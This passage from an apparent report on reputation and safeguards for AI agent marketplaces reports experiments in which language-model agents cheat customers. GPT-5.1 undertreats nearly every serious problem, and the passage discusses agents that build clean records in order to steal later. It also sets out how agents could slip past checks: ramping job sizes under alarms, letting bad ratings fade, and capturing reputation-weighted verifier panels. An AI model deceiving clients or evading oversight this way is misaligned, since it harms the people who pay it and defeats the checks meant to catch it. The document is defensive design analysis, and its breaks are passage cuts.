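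The paper describes warrants as nearly twice as effective as reputation at increasing sales. A warrant added about 0.31 sales per product per round, and each additional point of net rating added 0.16. But this compares a warrant with only one more good rating, and two more would increase sales about as much as a warrant. Products with a warrant also made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier, which is clearer evidence that warrants help newcomers.

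In both TruthMarketTwin and the working paper, a program that always knew the true quality decided the challenges, so neither experiment can show how well warrants work when a verifier makes mistakes or takes bribes.

### A newer model selling expert services

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, cheated much more consistently in another market. Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services, such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four expert sellers competed for four consumers over 16 rounds, and everyone knew the number of rounds in advance.

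In each round, a consumer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the experts could tell which. A big treatment cost the expert $6 and fixed either problem. A small treatment cost $2 and fixed only a small problem. The consumer gained $10 from a solved problem and nothing from an unsolved one, but paid the expert either way. Consumers could instead stay home and receive $1.60. An expert could cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem, or by charging for the big treatment after giving the small one.

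Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets under each set of conditions. In some markets, consumers could recognise an expert they had used before. This was the only form of reputation, since consumers saw no public score and heard nothing from one another. The table shows how often experts gave the small treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

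| Experts | Consumers can't recognise them | Consumers can recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |

One sentence in the prompt made far more difference than recognition did. This matters to anyone who selects agents by reputation score, because a client usually can't see an agent's instructions.

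The effect of recognition on consumers' income varied with the experts' goal. Recognition raised the four consumers' total income over 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when the experts were maximising their own payoff. That $55 was about half of the $102 the consumers would have received by staying at home.

The consumers mostly looked at prices. They stayed away at first, but almost all of them bought once competition had lowered prices, even though the experts kept cheating. In the market where consumers earned $55, they paid $4.10 on average. A consumer who always gets the small treatment has half of its problems solved, so each visit was worth about 5 − 4.10 = $0.90, less than the $1.60 for staying at home. Consumers could have punished a bad expert by going to another, but they gain nothing by switching when every expert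 cheats. The experts had no need to build trust before defecting, because they could cheat from the start and keep their customers.

GPT-5.1 cheated almost every time without any stated goal, whereas GPT-4o cheated on a minority of products when told to maximise profit. The two markets differ too much to conclude from this that newer models are less honest. Erlei and Meub called the participants "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided moral language, which may have made cheating look like an ordinary move in a game. A fair comparison would require running both models in the same market.

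### Cooperation through gossip

Self-interested agents behaved much better in an experiment where they could warn one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in several games, including a simulated market. In the simplest, a donation game, one agent (the donor) can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. Afterwards the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, such as praise, and the donor's later partners can read it before deciding whether to help.

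An agent that donates in one round is a recipient in the next. If others help only those with a clean record, donating costs *c* now and brings *b* one round later. With β as the discount factor again, donating is worthwhile when

−*c* + β*b* ≥ 0, or β ≥ *c*/*b*

If helping costs $2 and is worth $5, an agent should donate as long as it values a dollar next round at 40 cents or more, provided the game has no known end. With a known last round, Zhu and colleagues prove that purely selfish agents never donate, even if everyone can see everything. Gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation in an endless game either, because donating just loses money if nobody acts on the messages.

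In the experiments, gossip consistently increased cooperation and the group's total income. Agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. They also coped with false gossip by checking it against their own experience. A good-or-bad signal could not fully replace the written messages.

Models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them later and withheld cooperation when it would not. Ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it was against their interests. This makes reasoning models good partners over a long series of jobs but suggests that they would be more likely to betray a client on the last job or an unusually large one. An agent that cooperates for a long time before defecting is also much harder to spot than one that defects persistently.

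### Why the results differ

A known final round can't explain all the differences. TruthMarketTwin and the market for expert services both had a fixed number of rounds, so selfish agents should cheat throughout both, but GPT-4o was honest on most of its sales.

What other agents could learn and how they responded probably matter more. In the donation game, news of a defection reached everybody, and a defector lost help from agents it had never met. In the market for expert services, a cheated consumer could tell nobody, and consumers kept buying from cheats anyway. TruthMarketTwin published its ratings, but a seller with terrible ratings still sold everything. Gossip worked where a bad record reduced an agent's future income.

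Penalties within a single deal don't depend on future income. A seller that forfeits $8 loses it even in the last round, and can't recover it by taking a new name. Similarly, when Erlei and Meub required experts in one-off markets to solve the consumer's problem, every consumer bought, although selfish experts still overcharged. No single experiment varied the time horizon, the information and the penalties separately, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

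### What the experiments have not tested

None of these experiments shows a deployed agent building a good record over months in order to betray somebody. The markets for products and expert services lasted at most 16 rounds, and the most expensive product in TruthMarketTwin cost $8, so no seller faced anything like the jump from $20 jobs to a $15,000 one.

In a more direct test, researchers would give many copies of an agent the same record of small honest jobs, then offer some of them another small job and the rest a very large one, without mentioning cheating. If only the copies offered the large job stole, the size of the temptation would be the cause, but that wouldn't show that they had planned the theft. To test for planning, researchers could tell one group at the start that only agents with long clean records will be offered large jobs, and tell another group nothing. If the informed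 group were more honest on the small jobs and stole more often on the large ones, that would suggest its agents had been honest in order to get the chance to steal later.

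## Changing the score to resist delayed defection

The table shows how three common changes to the beta formula would affect the score of the agent with 300 clean jobs if it stole the $15,000 and then honestly completed 45 more $20 jobs.

| Rule | Before the theft | After it | 45 jobs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beta formula | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
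| Each failure counts ten times | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| Each $20 of value counts as one job | 0.997 | 0.286 | 0.315 |

### Forgetting old jobs

A forgetting factor of 0.95 gives the score a memory of about 20 jobs. The theft now lowers the score about 14 times as much as under the plain formula, but after 45 more jobs the theft has only a tenth of its original weight (0.95^45 = 0.10). At ten jobs a day, those 45 jobs take less than five days.

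Forgetting works best against an agent that turns bad and stays bad. It does little against a single theft or an agent that alternates good and bad periods. It also penalizes honest agents, because a flawless record can't score above 0.955 and one wrongful rejection lowers a score as much as a theft does.

*Ranking in evolving complex networks*, a 2017 review, describes two ways to discount old ratings, by their order or by their dates. An agent that steals has to do more jobs before the theft fades if ratings are discounted by order, but it may only have to wait if they are discounted by date. Johnson's protocol partly avoids this problem by shrinking the success and failure counts by the same proportion, so an inactive agent keeps its score but with less evidence behind it.

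### Cairn's fading scores

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, take the other approach. Their service, Cairn, lets AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Each rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and loses half its weight every three days. Cairn computes a beta score μ from the faded ratings and then pulls it towards 1/2 when there is little evidence:

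score = *c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3)

Here *n* is the total weight of the faded ratings, and *c* is the confidence that Cairn publishes with the score. This adjustment, called shrinkage, limits the effect of any single rating. If a new agent's first rating is the worst possible, μ is 1/3 and *c* is 1/4, so its score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458.

Suppose the agent with 300 clean jobs did ten a day and received a perfect rating for each. Its Cairn score would be 0.947, and a rating of 0 for the theft would lower it to 0.927. If it then stopped working for two weeks, its score would fall to 0.581. An honest agent with the same history but no theft would score 0.584 after the same two weeks off. After a month both would look like newcomers, so the thief could escape its bad record without changing its name.

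Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in 100 random simulation runs, using a slightly stronger shrinkage constant of 5. Some agents gave a set number of correct answers and then only wrong ones. The system flagged 95% of these agents before the simulation ended, and flagged the rest when the runs were longer. A flagged agent received little work while its bad ratings faded, then returned to the pool, gave more wrong answers and was flagged again.

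The system eventually caught 95% of these agents, but that figure doesn't measure the harm they did before they were caught. They also kept giving wrong answers, which is much easier to detect than one large theft. They always rated others truthfully, so the simulation didn't test a verifier that turns dishonest after a long honest record.

Another test, with agents that lied from the start, showed that detection depends on how clients choose agents. When clients chose at random, the F1 score for detecting liars was 1.00, and when they favoured agents with higher scores it was 0.94. When they refused all agents below a fixed score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because clients didn't hire the doubtful agents and so produced no evidence against them. A liar without clients does little harm, but a client who doesn't use the same filter won't be able to tell from its record that it lies.

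### Heavier penalties for failures

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) models organisations that both cooperate and compete. In its model, reputation is quick to lose and slow to regain. Reputation damage runs from 0 to 1, and trust cannot exceed 1 minus the damage. With typical settings, a violation of full severity raises the damage by 60% of the gap between its current level and 1, and the damage then fades by 3% per period.

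A first violation therefore caps trust at 0.40, and after 33 clean periods the cap is only 0.78. If each job is one period and an agent steals every 30th job, its cap recovers to about 0.75 before the second theft and to about 0.71 before later ones. Under the forgetting factor of 0.98, the same agent's score stayed between 0.94 and 0.96. A client who requires a score of at least 0.8 would stop hiring the agent after the first theft, so alternating between honest work and theft no longer works.

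Slow recovery of trust doesn't deter an agent on its last job, but it can hurt honest agents, because heavy penalties magnify the effect of a verifier's mistakes. If the selective verifier wrongly rejects 10% of an honest agent's work and every rejection counts as a full violation, the agent's cap averages only 0.33. Severe penalties therefore need either very accurate verdicts or a good way to appeal.

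### Weighting jobs by their value

Weighting by value has the largest effect in the table. The theft counts as 750 small failures, and the agent would need about 6,460 more honest $20 jobs to get back to 0.9. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) gives the example of a seller that completes five honest sales worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. With strictly proportional weights, the dishonest sale would cancel almost three of the honest ones.

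This hinders an agent that wants to keep trading after a large theft, but not one that leaves. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, a 2011 proposal of the same kind, acknowledges that cheating and leaving can still be profitable if the transaction is valuable enough. This approach also hurts honest agents that attempt large jobs, because one honest failure can outweigh years of small successes.

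Value weighting also rewards fake trades. An owner who pays $15,000 from one of its addresses to another loses only the fee, and the fake job counts as much as 750 real ones. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of such tricks using 66.1 million payments that AI agents made for online services. One ranking it examines adds up what each provider has received from buyers who share a supplier with the client. An attacker could reach the top for about two cents by paying a trivial amount to a shared supplier and a large amount to itself.

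Ramji and colleagues' alternative treats the payment record as a network of pipes, each as wide as the amount paid. Trust flows from the client to the suppliers it already uses, then to those suppliers' other customers, and from them to new providers. An attacker can make the last pipe as wide as it likes by paying itself, but it can widen the previous pipe only by spending real money at an honest supplier. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can't exceed that spending, however many identities it has. Under their best version, reaching the top for all 813 test buyers would cost $8,259, a fifth of what those buyers had spent in total.

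The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover an agent with 300 genuine clients. The payment record also doesn't show whether the buyer got what it paid for. If a client pays $15,000 in advance and receives nothing, the payment still goes on the thief's record and could raise the thief's score.

### Separate scores for value bands

*ReputationPro*, a 2013 paper on trust in online shopping, argues that a reputation score should depend on the deal the client is considering as well as on past deals. It objects that most models compute one number from past deals and apply it to any future deal. One way to make the score depend on the deal is to keep separate scores for jobs below $100, from $100 to $1,000, from $1,000 to $10,000, and above $10,000.

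The agent then has 300 successes in the lowest band and an empty record in the highest, where the beta formula gives it 0.5. This is the most useful change to the score for the new client, because it shows the lack of evidence before the client commits any money. A marketplace could also publish a verifier's sensitivity by value band, if it had enough known bad cases in each band.

Bands don't limit how many small jobs an agent can defect on at once. The highest band also has no upper limit, so honest $15,000 jobs would qualify an agent for a $1 million one. Bands also make it hard for an honest agent to get its first large job. Borrowing evidence from the band below would help that agent but bring back the weakness that Xia and Wang found in borrowing between skills.

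### Fees and slow starts for new identities

A marketplace can make identity resets more expensive by charging newcomers a fee or giving them only poorly paid work at first. In Johnson's protocol, newcomers start by reviewing only low-stakes topics.

In the earlier example, a caught thief lost $19 if it had to do ten unprofitable jobs under a new name. A $50 entry fee raises that loss to about $69, well above the $18 it could gain by stealing the payment for an ordinary job. But the loss can never exceed $198, because a thief won't return if it would have to pay more than its future business is worth, so no entry fee can deter a theft that gains the agent $13,500. An honest newcomer would also pay the $50, which equals its profit on 25 jobs.

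Fees on individual ratings have a similar side effect. *Feedback based Reputation on top of the Bitcoin Blockchain* (2015) proposes a voting fee that limits how fast a seller can buy itself good ratings. But the fee on a free service is zero, so a free service can't earn any reputation.

A marketplace can also require newcomers to spend time instead of money. Ramji and colleagues tried weighting by the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. This predicted buyers' next choices better than any of their other weights, and an attacker can't fake 30 days of payments in one day. But it doesn't deter a patient defector, who would wait 30 days anyway.

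### Resetting the record after a change

When an agent's owner or model changes, the marketplace could reset its counts to zero, which gives a score of 0.5, or keep a fraction of them. If it kept a tenth of the 300 successes, the score would be 31/32, or 0.969, based on the equivalent of only 30 jobs. Resets hinder anyone who buys a good record to exploit it, but not an owner who builds a good record and then defects without changing the model.

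Resetting a score when an agent's owner or model changes works only if the marketplace learns of the change. A registry can record the transfer of an identity token, but not a private sale of the password that controls it, and an operator can replace the model without changing the agent's address. A full reset gives operators a reason to hide such changes, or to put off upgrades that would make their agents safer.

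Separate records of the model's skill and the owner's honesty would be better than one combined record. When the owner switches to a new model, the old evidence about skill becomes unreliable, but the owner's history of paying refunds and keeping promises is still relevant. If the agent is sold, the model may be as capable as before, but the new owner's honesty is unknown.

### Alarms for sudden change

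*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, a 2026 proposal, recommends comparing short-term with long-term behaviour to detect participants who repeatedly build a reputation and then exploit it. For instance, a marketplace could raise an alarm whenever an agent with a long clean record fails two of its last 20 jobs.

This would catch a burst of failures once the ratings arrive, but an agent that steals on every 30th job would never trigger it. Among 1,000 honest agents with a 1% failure rate, about 17 would trigger a false alarm by failing two or more times in any given 20 jobs.

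An alarm based on job size can go off before any theft, because it compares the new job with the agent's record. The $15,000 job is 750 times the agent's usual job size. But if the alarm goes off only when a job is more than twice as large as the largest so far, the agent can avoid it by first doing nine honest jobs of $40, $80 and so on up to $10,240. At a 10% profit, a competent agent would earn about $2,000 from these jobs while making its record look normal. A stricter alarm would slow this agent down, but it would also slow down every honest agent whose business is growing.

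### How often to check an agent with a good record

Checking costs money, so clients and marketplaces may want to check trusted agents less often. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models a player that checks its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, and then checks each round with probability *p*. The model also includes a delayed defector, which cooperates until that threshold and then always defects. In a long relationship, the defector exploits its partner for 1/*p* rounds on average before a check exposes it, or 20 rounds if *p* is 5%.

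Reduced checking still beat constant checking when the cost of a check was high enough. It did best in long relationships with intermediate stakes. The cost of a check in this model doesn't grow with the stakes, so saving on checks matters less when a betrayal would cause a very large loss.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a 2026 study of networks of language-model agents, includes a design that sets each agent's trust level from ten warm-up questions and then freezes it, so an agent that starts giving bad answers at the eleventh question keeps its trust level. Another design keeps updating trust on a random 20% of questions, which leaves an 11% chance that ten bad answers in a row all go unchecked.

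Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, derives a falling rate of checks from the incentives on both sides. In each round an agent privately chooses whether to deceive a client, and the client chooses whether to trust it or pay for a check. The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Everybody can see whether the client checked, and checks never make mistakes.
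- The gain from deception, *B*, is the same in every round.
- A detected deception ends the relationship, or in a variation leads to a period of probation.
- The agent may be a type that never deceives, and the client may be a type that always checks.

A clean check makes the client more confident that the agent is honest, while an unchecked round teaches it nothing about the agent. Lukyanov finds an equilibrium in which the client checks while its confidence is below some cutoff and checks less as confidence grows. At the point where the agent is indifferent between honesty and deception, the probability of a check is

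*p* = *B*/(δ*J*)

δ is the discount factor, written β in the earlier calculations, and *J* is the future value at stake in a check. Lukyanov defines *J* as the difference between the agent's future after a clean check and its future after going unchecked. But the paper's own payoffs imply that a caught agent loses its whole future, so that is the better measure of *J*.

In a special case, Lukyanov assumes that *J* equals *B*/(1 − δ), the value of gaining *B* in every round for ever. *B* then cancels out and the formula becomes (1 − δ)/δ, or about 1% when δ is 0.99. This assumption makes the value of the agent's future grow in proportion to the temptation, so the result is not a safe rate for every size of temptation.

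### When the possible gain grows with reputation

Lukyanov's model keeps *B* fixed, so what follows is an inference from its formula and not a result of the paper. For the agent with 300 clean jobs, the discounted future δ*J* is $198. The probability of a check needed to deter theft is then:

| Situation | Gain from theft | Future at stake | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary $20 job | $18 | $198 | 9% |
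| All present and future jobs grow to $200 | $180 | $1,980 | 9% |
| A single $100 job | $90 | $198 | 45% |
| A single $220 job | $198 | $198 | 100% |
| A single $15,000 job | $13,500 | $198 | Impossible |

If a better reputation increases the gain from defecting and the value of future work in proportion, the necessary detection rate stays the same. The rate can safely fall only if the value of future work grows faster than the gain. When one job is much larger than the agent's usual business, the rate has to rise, and above $220 even certain detection isn't enough if it comes after the agent has taken the money.

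Lukyanov's client can also relax its checks because it has grown surer that the agent is honest. That argument fails if some agents are honest only on small jobs. In the imaginary market described earlier, 5.9% of agents with 300 clean jobs would steal on a large one, and more small jobs don't lower that share. Skipping a check on a $15,000 job therefore costs the client about $880 on average, but skipping one on a $20 job costs nothing, because these agents are honest on small jobs. A $40 check before payment is worth buying only on the large job, although the agent's reputation is the same for both.

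Lukyanov's general result supports the same conclusion, since a larger *B* makes the client keep checking at higher levels of confidence. Some remarks in the paper state the opposite, but they conflict with its formula. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2025) describes an equilibrium in which a grant administrator audits agencies with intermediate reputations, and an opportunistic agency diverts any unaudited money.

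A long period without checks can weaken deterrence even if the inspector is trying to check. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies firms that don't know whether their inspector can carry out many audits. Each missed audit makes them more likely to think it can't. Under certain conditions, a long enough silence leads every opportunistic firm to break the rules, though the silence may have to be very long if the firms are patient. A marketplace that deliberately reduces its checks could also lead agents to think it can't carry out many.

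### A constant rate or one tied to exposure

Suppose a marketplace handles 990 jobs worth $20 each and ten worth $15,000 each, and can afford 50 rechecks. If it picks jobs to recheck uniformly at random, each job has a 5% chance of a recheck, and the rechecks cover an expected 5% of the money at risk. If it instead rechecks all ten large jobs and a random 40 of the small ones, the rate for small jobs falls only to 4%, and the rechecks cover 89% of the money at risk.

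The checking rate should depend on the agent's total exposure as well as the price of each job, because an agent can defect on many jobs at once. An agent with ten $20 jobs open can gain $180 by defecting on all of them. To deter that, the marketplace needs a 91% chance of catching at least one defection, so it must check each job with a probability of about 21%, rather than 9%. If the agent has more than eleven such jobs open, no checking rate is high enough to deter it.

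Honest agents with large jobs would wait longer for their money under this rule. With a sharp threshold, a dishonest agent or verifier would also know exactly which jobs are safe to cheat on, so the rate should rise gradually and stay above zero for small jobs.

### Before the first betrayal

An honest agent and one that is waiting to steal can have identical records until the $15,000 job arrives. Any formula that computes a score from past acts must give identical records the same score, so a stricter formula can't lower the thief's score before the theft without lowering the honest agent's equally. The theft changes the score that the next client sees, but by then the client who offered the job has already lost the money.

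## Keeping reputation apart from decisions that move value

A stricter formula can't lower the thief's score before the theft, but a marketplace can limit what a good score allows. Under the separation principle, a reputation score may help a client decide whom to consider, in what order, and whose work to check first. A score must not by itself release money, raise a spending limit, waive a check or make a verdict final. Those decisions need either evidence about the job at hand, such as a test of the delivered patch, or collateral that covers the possible loss.

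The agent's record of 300 clean jobs could therefore put it at the top of the new client's shortlist, but would not be enough to give it control of the $15,000.

The principle allows a marketplace to add checks or refuse an agent a job because of a bad score, since the agent loses only some business if that decision is wrong. It doesn't allow the marketplace to drop the last safeguard because of a good score, since somebody would lose the money if the agent then cheated or failed.

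### Where the principle comes from

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls reputation "a layered signal, never a single gate". The paper proposes using reputation for ranking, rate limits and choosing whom to check, but "not to waive core safety guarantees".

This conclusion comes from comparing six reasons one agent might have to trust another. The table's last column applies the comparison to an agent that builds a good record and then steals.

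| Trust model | What the client relies on | Effect on a delayed defector |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Credentials that the agent or a third party has signed | May identify the owner, which helps after a theft |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | None |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that particular steps took place | Exposes false claims about this job, if somebody can specify what to prove |
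| Stake | A deposit that misconduct forfeits | Deters theft if the deposit is large enough |
| Reputation | Ratings of past work | Deters only thefts worth less than the agent's future business |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Caps the loss whatever the agent intends |

Hu and Rong conclude from a conceptual comparison, without experiments, that no single model is enough. They call delayed defection "reputation milking", and they list "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent defects on a large transaction after many small ones, as a weakness of stakes.

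Their blueprint sorts actions into four tiers by the harm they could do. T0, the lowest, covers only reading public information. T1 allows small, reversible payments. T2 covers high-stakes actions, probably including the $15,000 job, and requires proofs or the agreement of several verifiers, along with a stake or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. T3 adds human approval for safety-critical work. Reputation may rank the eligible agents in T2, but it never replaces the proofs. Even this strict proposal lets reputation have a small effect on payments in T1, where an agent that reaches a minimum score can have its probationary limits lifted.

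Other sources only imply the principle. De Rossi and colleagues want "security proportional to value at risk", which would mean stronger safeguards for a $15,000 job than for a $20 one. But they also offer reputation as one of the safeguards a developer can choose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes an agent's reputation, its public history, from trust, a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. Yet the paper lets reputation determine how much autonomy an agent gets.

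Crapis and colleagues use "separation of concerns" in a narrower sense. In their payment standard, ERC-8183, one program handles payment and another handles reputation, but an optional add-on can reconnect them.

### Escrow released on a check of this job

Escrow is the most direct way to keep reputation out of payment decisions, because the agent is paid only after someone approves that particular piece of work. The core contract of ERC-8183 doesn't use reputation scores, so an agent with 300 successful jobs must meet the same condition as a new one.

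This makes the verifier, rather than the agent, the source of much of the risk. Besides giving the final verdict, the verifier can reject a funded job before the agent has submitted anything. It can also deny an agent its fee by staying silent until the deadline. The client may name itself as the verifier, which would let it inspect good work, reject it and take the money back. An agent should accept such a job only if it trusts the client.

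Another problem is that the example code published with the draft pays the verifier a percentage of the price for approving a job and nothing for rejecting it. At 1%, the verifier would earn $150 for approving the $15,000 job. A verifier that honestly reports a fault earns nothing, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove that reason. In the forum discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, developers of a verifier service on a test network reported charging a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs instead of their proportional one. They required no stake at that stage.

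Another comment on the draft by Crapis and colleagues asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be faster when nobody disputes the work. Letting clients do this seems safe as long as they can't also take the money back, because a client that pays too early mainly harms itself. The verifier would then control only the disputed payments. (A client that is itself an AI agent could still be tricked into paying.)

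Escrow protects only the money held in it. In one of the draft's examples, an agent exchanges a client's money for another currency. The client's fee goes into escrow, but the money to be exchanged goes straight to the agent when the job starts. The agent must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. If it never submits, the client gets the fee back, but the example describes no way to recover the rest. If the verifier rejects the job, the add-on returns the deposited currency to the agent. An agent that received $15,000 this way could keep it and lose only its fee.

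### A cap on everything the agent could take at once

Suppose the marketplace caps the agent's exposure at $500. The agent can still exchange the $15,000, but it receives the money in 30 parts of $500, each released after a verifier has confirmed that the client received the previous part in the new currency. The most that the agent can steal falls from $15,000 to $500. At $40 each, 30 checks would cost $1,200, which is 8% of the job and most of a $1,500 profit, so the method suits work that a program can check cheaply. It also requires a job that divides into useful parts, such as a currency exchange but not the purchase of a single expensive machine.

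The cap has to cover all the agent's open jobs together. If it applied to each client separately, the agent could hold $500 from each of 30 clients and again steal $15,000. The cap also has to cover all agents with the same owner, who could otherwise spread the jobs over 30 names. Even then, agents with different owners may defect together if they run on the same model. If 200 of them had $500 each, the loss would be $100,000.

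Verifiers need a cap too. A verifier with 30 pending verdicts on $500 escrows controls $15,000, just as it would with one large job.

A job should count towards the cap until the marketplace knows how it turned out, which may be long after the agent has been paid. In an earlier example, ratings took 14 days to appear, and an agent doing ten $20 jobs a day could collect $2,800 before the first bad one. A $500 cap would reduce that loss to $500. But it would also limit an honest agent to 25 unrated jobs at a time, or fewer than two a day, and its income would fall from $20 a day to less than $4. The cap that an honest agent needs is

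cap = value of its jobs per day × days until the outcome is known

If each job takes 14 days to check, an honest agent that does $200 of work a day needs a cap of $200 × 14 = $2,800. If the marketplace could check each job within a day, a cap of $200 would be enough. Faster checks therefore let a marketplace keep the cap low without holding back honest agents.

Waiting periods delay the payment after a verdict so that a client or a second verifier has time to object. ERC-8183 pays as soon as the verifier approves, although an add-on could block the approval until a set time after submission. A delay helps only if somebody examines the work in the meantime and can still stop the payment. Three days would be enough to rerun a set of tests, but not to discover that a patch crashes after three months. The delay also means that honest agents get their money later.

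### How large a stake must be when the thief keeps the money

Let *G* be the gain from a theft, *S* the stake, and *d* the chance that somebody catches the thief and proves the theft. Assume that the thief keeps the money even if it is caught, because it has already moved the money elsewhere. Its expected profit is then *G* − *dS*, so theft doesn't pay if

*S* ≥ *G*/*d*

For the $15,000 job this gives:

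| Chance of being caught | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $300,000 |
| 20% | $75,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 |
| 100% | $15,000 |

(This counts the full $15,000 as the gain. The thief also gives up the $1,500 it could have earned honestly, so the true figures are a tenth lower.)

If a caught thief also had to return the money, the stake would need to be (1 − *d*)*G*/*d*. That is still $285,000 at a 5% chance of detection, but zero if detection is certain. Escrow with a reliable check before payment resembles certain detection, because the thief never gets the money.

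Stakes and checks are partly interchangeable, so a marketplace can compare their costs. Suppose that tying up money costs 5% a year, a job takes a week, and a check costs $40. A $300,000 stake then costs the agent $288 per job, and a $15,000 stake costs $14. Requiring the larger stake and checking one job in twenty costs about $290 per job, including an average of $2 for checks. Requiring the smaller stake and checking every job costs $54, and this stays cheaper as long as a check costs less than about $288. Few small operators could raise $300,000 in any case.

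Larger stakes also make wrongful forfeitures more expensive for honest agents. If one honest job in a thousand leads to a false finding of theft, an honest agent with a $300,000 stake loses an average of $300 per job, compared with $15 for the smaller stake. Hu and Rong recommend defining the grounds for forfeiture in advance and basing them on faults that others can reproduce, partly to prevent anyone from staging a violation.

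An agent's stake must cover the combined value of all its open jobs, for the same reason as the cap. Suppose the agent deposits $15,000, the marketplace checks every large job afterwards, and ten clients each hand over $15,000 on the same day. The agent can take $150,000 and forfeit only the $15,000 deposit. If the ten victims shared the forfeited money, each would recover only a tenth of its loss. The agent must also be unable to pledge the same deposit on a second marketplace.

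The marketplace has to catch only one of the ten thefts. If it has a 5% chance of detecting theft on each job, it has a 40.1% chance of catching at least one. The stake must therefore be at least $150,000/0.401, or about $374,000, compared with $300,000 for one job.

With the $500 cap, a $500 stake is enough if every job gets a reliable check, because the cap applies to all open jobs combined. The stake deters even an agent that plans to leave the market, and it is large enough to refund the clients in full. If the marketplace caught only 5% of single thefts, the agent would need a $10,000 stake for the same $500 of exposure. As the earlier model showed, a stake that is larger than necessary can weaken an honest agent's effort and sometimes increase the temptation to steal.

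### Drawing verifiers at random

A client or agent that chooses the verifier can choose one it owns or has bribed. If the marketplace draws one at random and 10% of verifiers are corrupt, the chance of getting a corrupt one is 10%. If it draws five and the majority decides, at least three must be corrupt to control the result, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

Weighting the votes by reputation can undo most of this improvement. Suppose the corrupt verifiers have judged small jobs well for a long time, so each of their votes counts three times as much as an honest newcomer's. Two corrupt verifiers can then outvote three honest ones by six to three, and the chance of a corrupt majority rises to 8.1%. Reputation weights improved routine decisions in Johnson's simulations, so they may be worth using for small jobs. But for a verdict that releases $15,000, equal votes prevent a verifier from using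 past good conduct to gain extra power over the money.

How the marketplace chooses verifiers also matters. A post in the forum discussion of Crapis and colleagues' draft describes a scheme that chooses them pseudo-randomly, favoring those with larger stakes, so that clients can't pick their own. It also requires a warm-up period and a minimum stake, which makes disposable verifiers more expensive. But an owner with 40% of the total stake would hold a majority on a five-member panel 32% of the time. Giving every verifier equal odds would avoid that problem but increase the reward for registering many fake verifiers, so it works best where the marketplace knows who owns each one.

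A panel also reduces the stake each verifier needs. To get a false approval of the $15,000 job, an agent would have to bribe three verifiers and could pay them at most $5,000 each. If detection were certain, each would need a stake of about $5,000 instead of $15,000. The marketplace should keep the verifiers' names secret until the votes are in, because an agent that knows who they are can try to bribe them.

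These calculations assume that verifiers make mistakes and take bribes independently. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot provide little more protection than one. Five expert reviews at $40 each cost $200, which is 1.3% of the price of a $15,000 job but ten times the price of a $20 job.

ERC-8183 allows only one verifier address per job, which the client sets when creating the job. But that address can belong to a program, which could draw a random panel after the agent submits its work and then report the panel's majority verdict. Chishti and colleagues also recommend random assignment and independent cross-checks for high-stakes tasks, even though their framework otherwise gives reputation much more control.

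### Designs that let reputation decide

In *AgentReputation*, a framework by Chishti and colleagues, a "policy engine" uses agents' records in the relevant kind of work to rank them and set their access to data and tools and how closely they are checked. In an example security audit of a program that handles $10 million, the agent with 30 expert-checked audits needs only a standard stake. The debugging specialist would have to deposit more as a risk premium, or the engine could reject it. An expert would still review any candidate's audit, so the design doesn't rely on reputation alone. The framework is a concept that Chishti and colleagues haven't tested.

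*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) ties spending limits directly to a score. It was issued in March as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, an internet standards body. The IETF lists it as an individual draft and has not endorsed it. In June, *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026) described a broader protocol as its replacement. But Sharif reissued the payment draft on 26 August, apparently with the same rules, and that version expires on 27 February 2027.

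The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to verified code, success rate, consistent behaviour, time in operation and a lack of anomalies. Each successful payment adds half a point, up to a bonus of 30. The dollar limits are the same in both protocols, but the minimum time an agent must spend at the previous level differs:

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Wait, payment draft | Wait, ATTP |
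|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None | 1 day |
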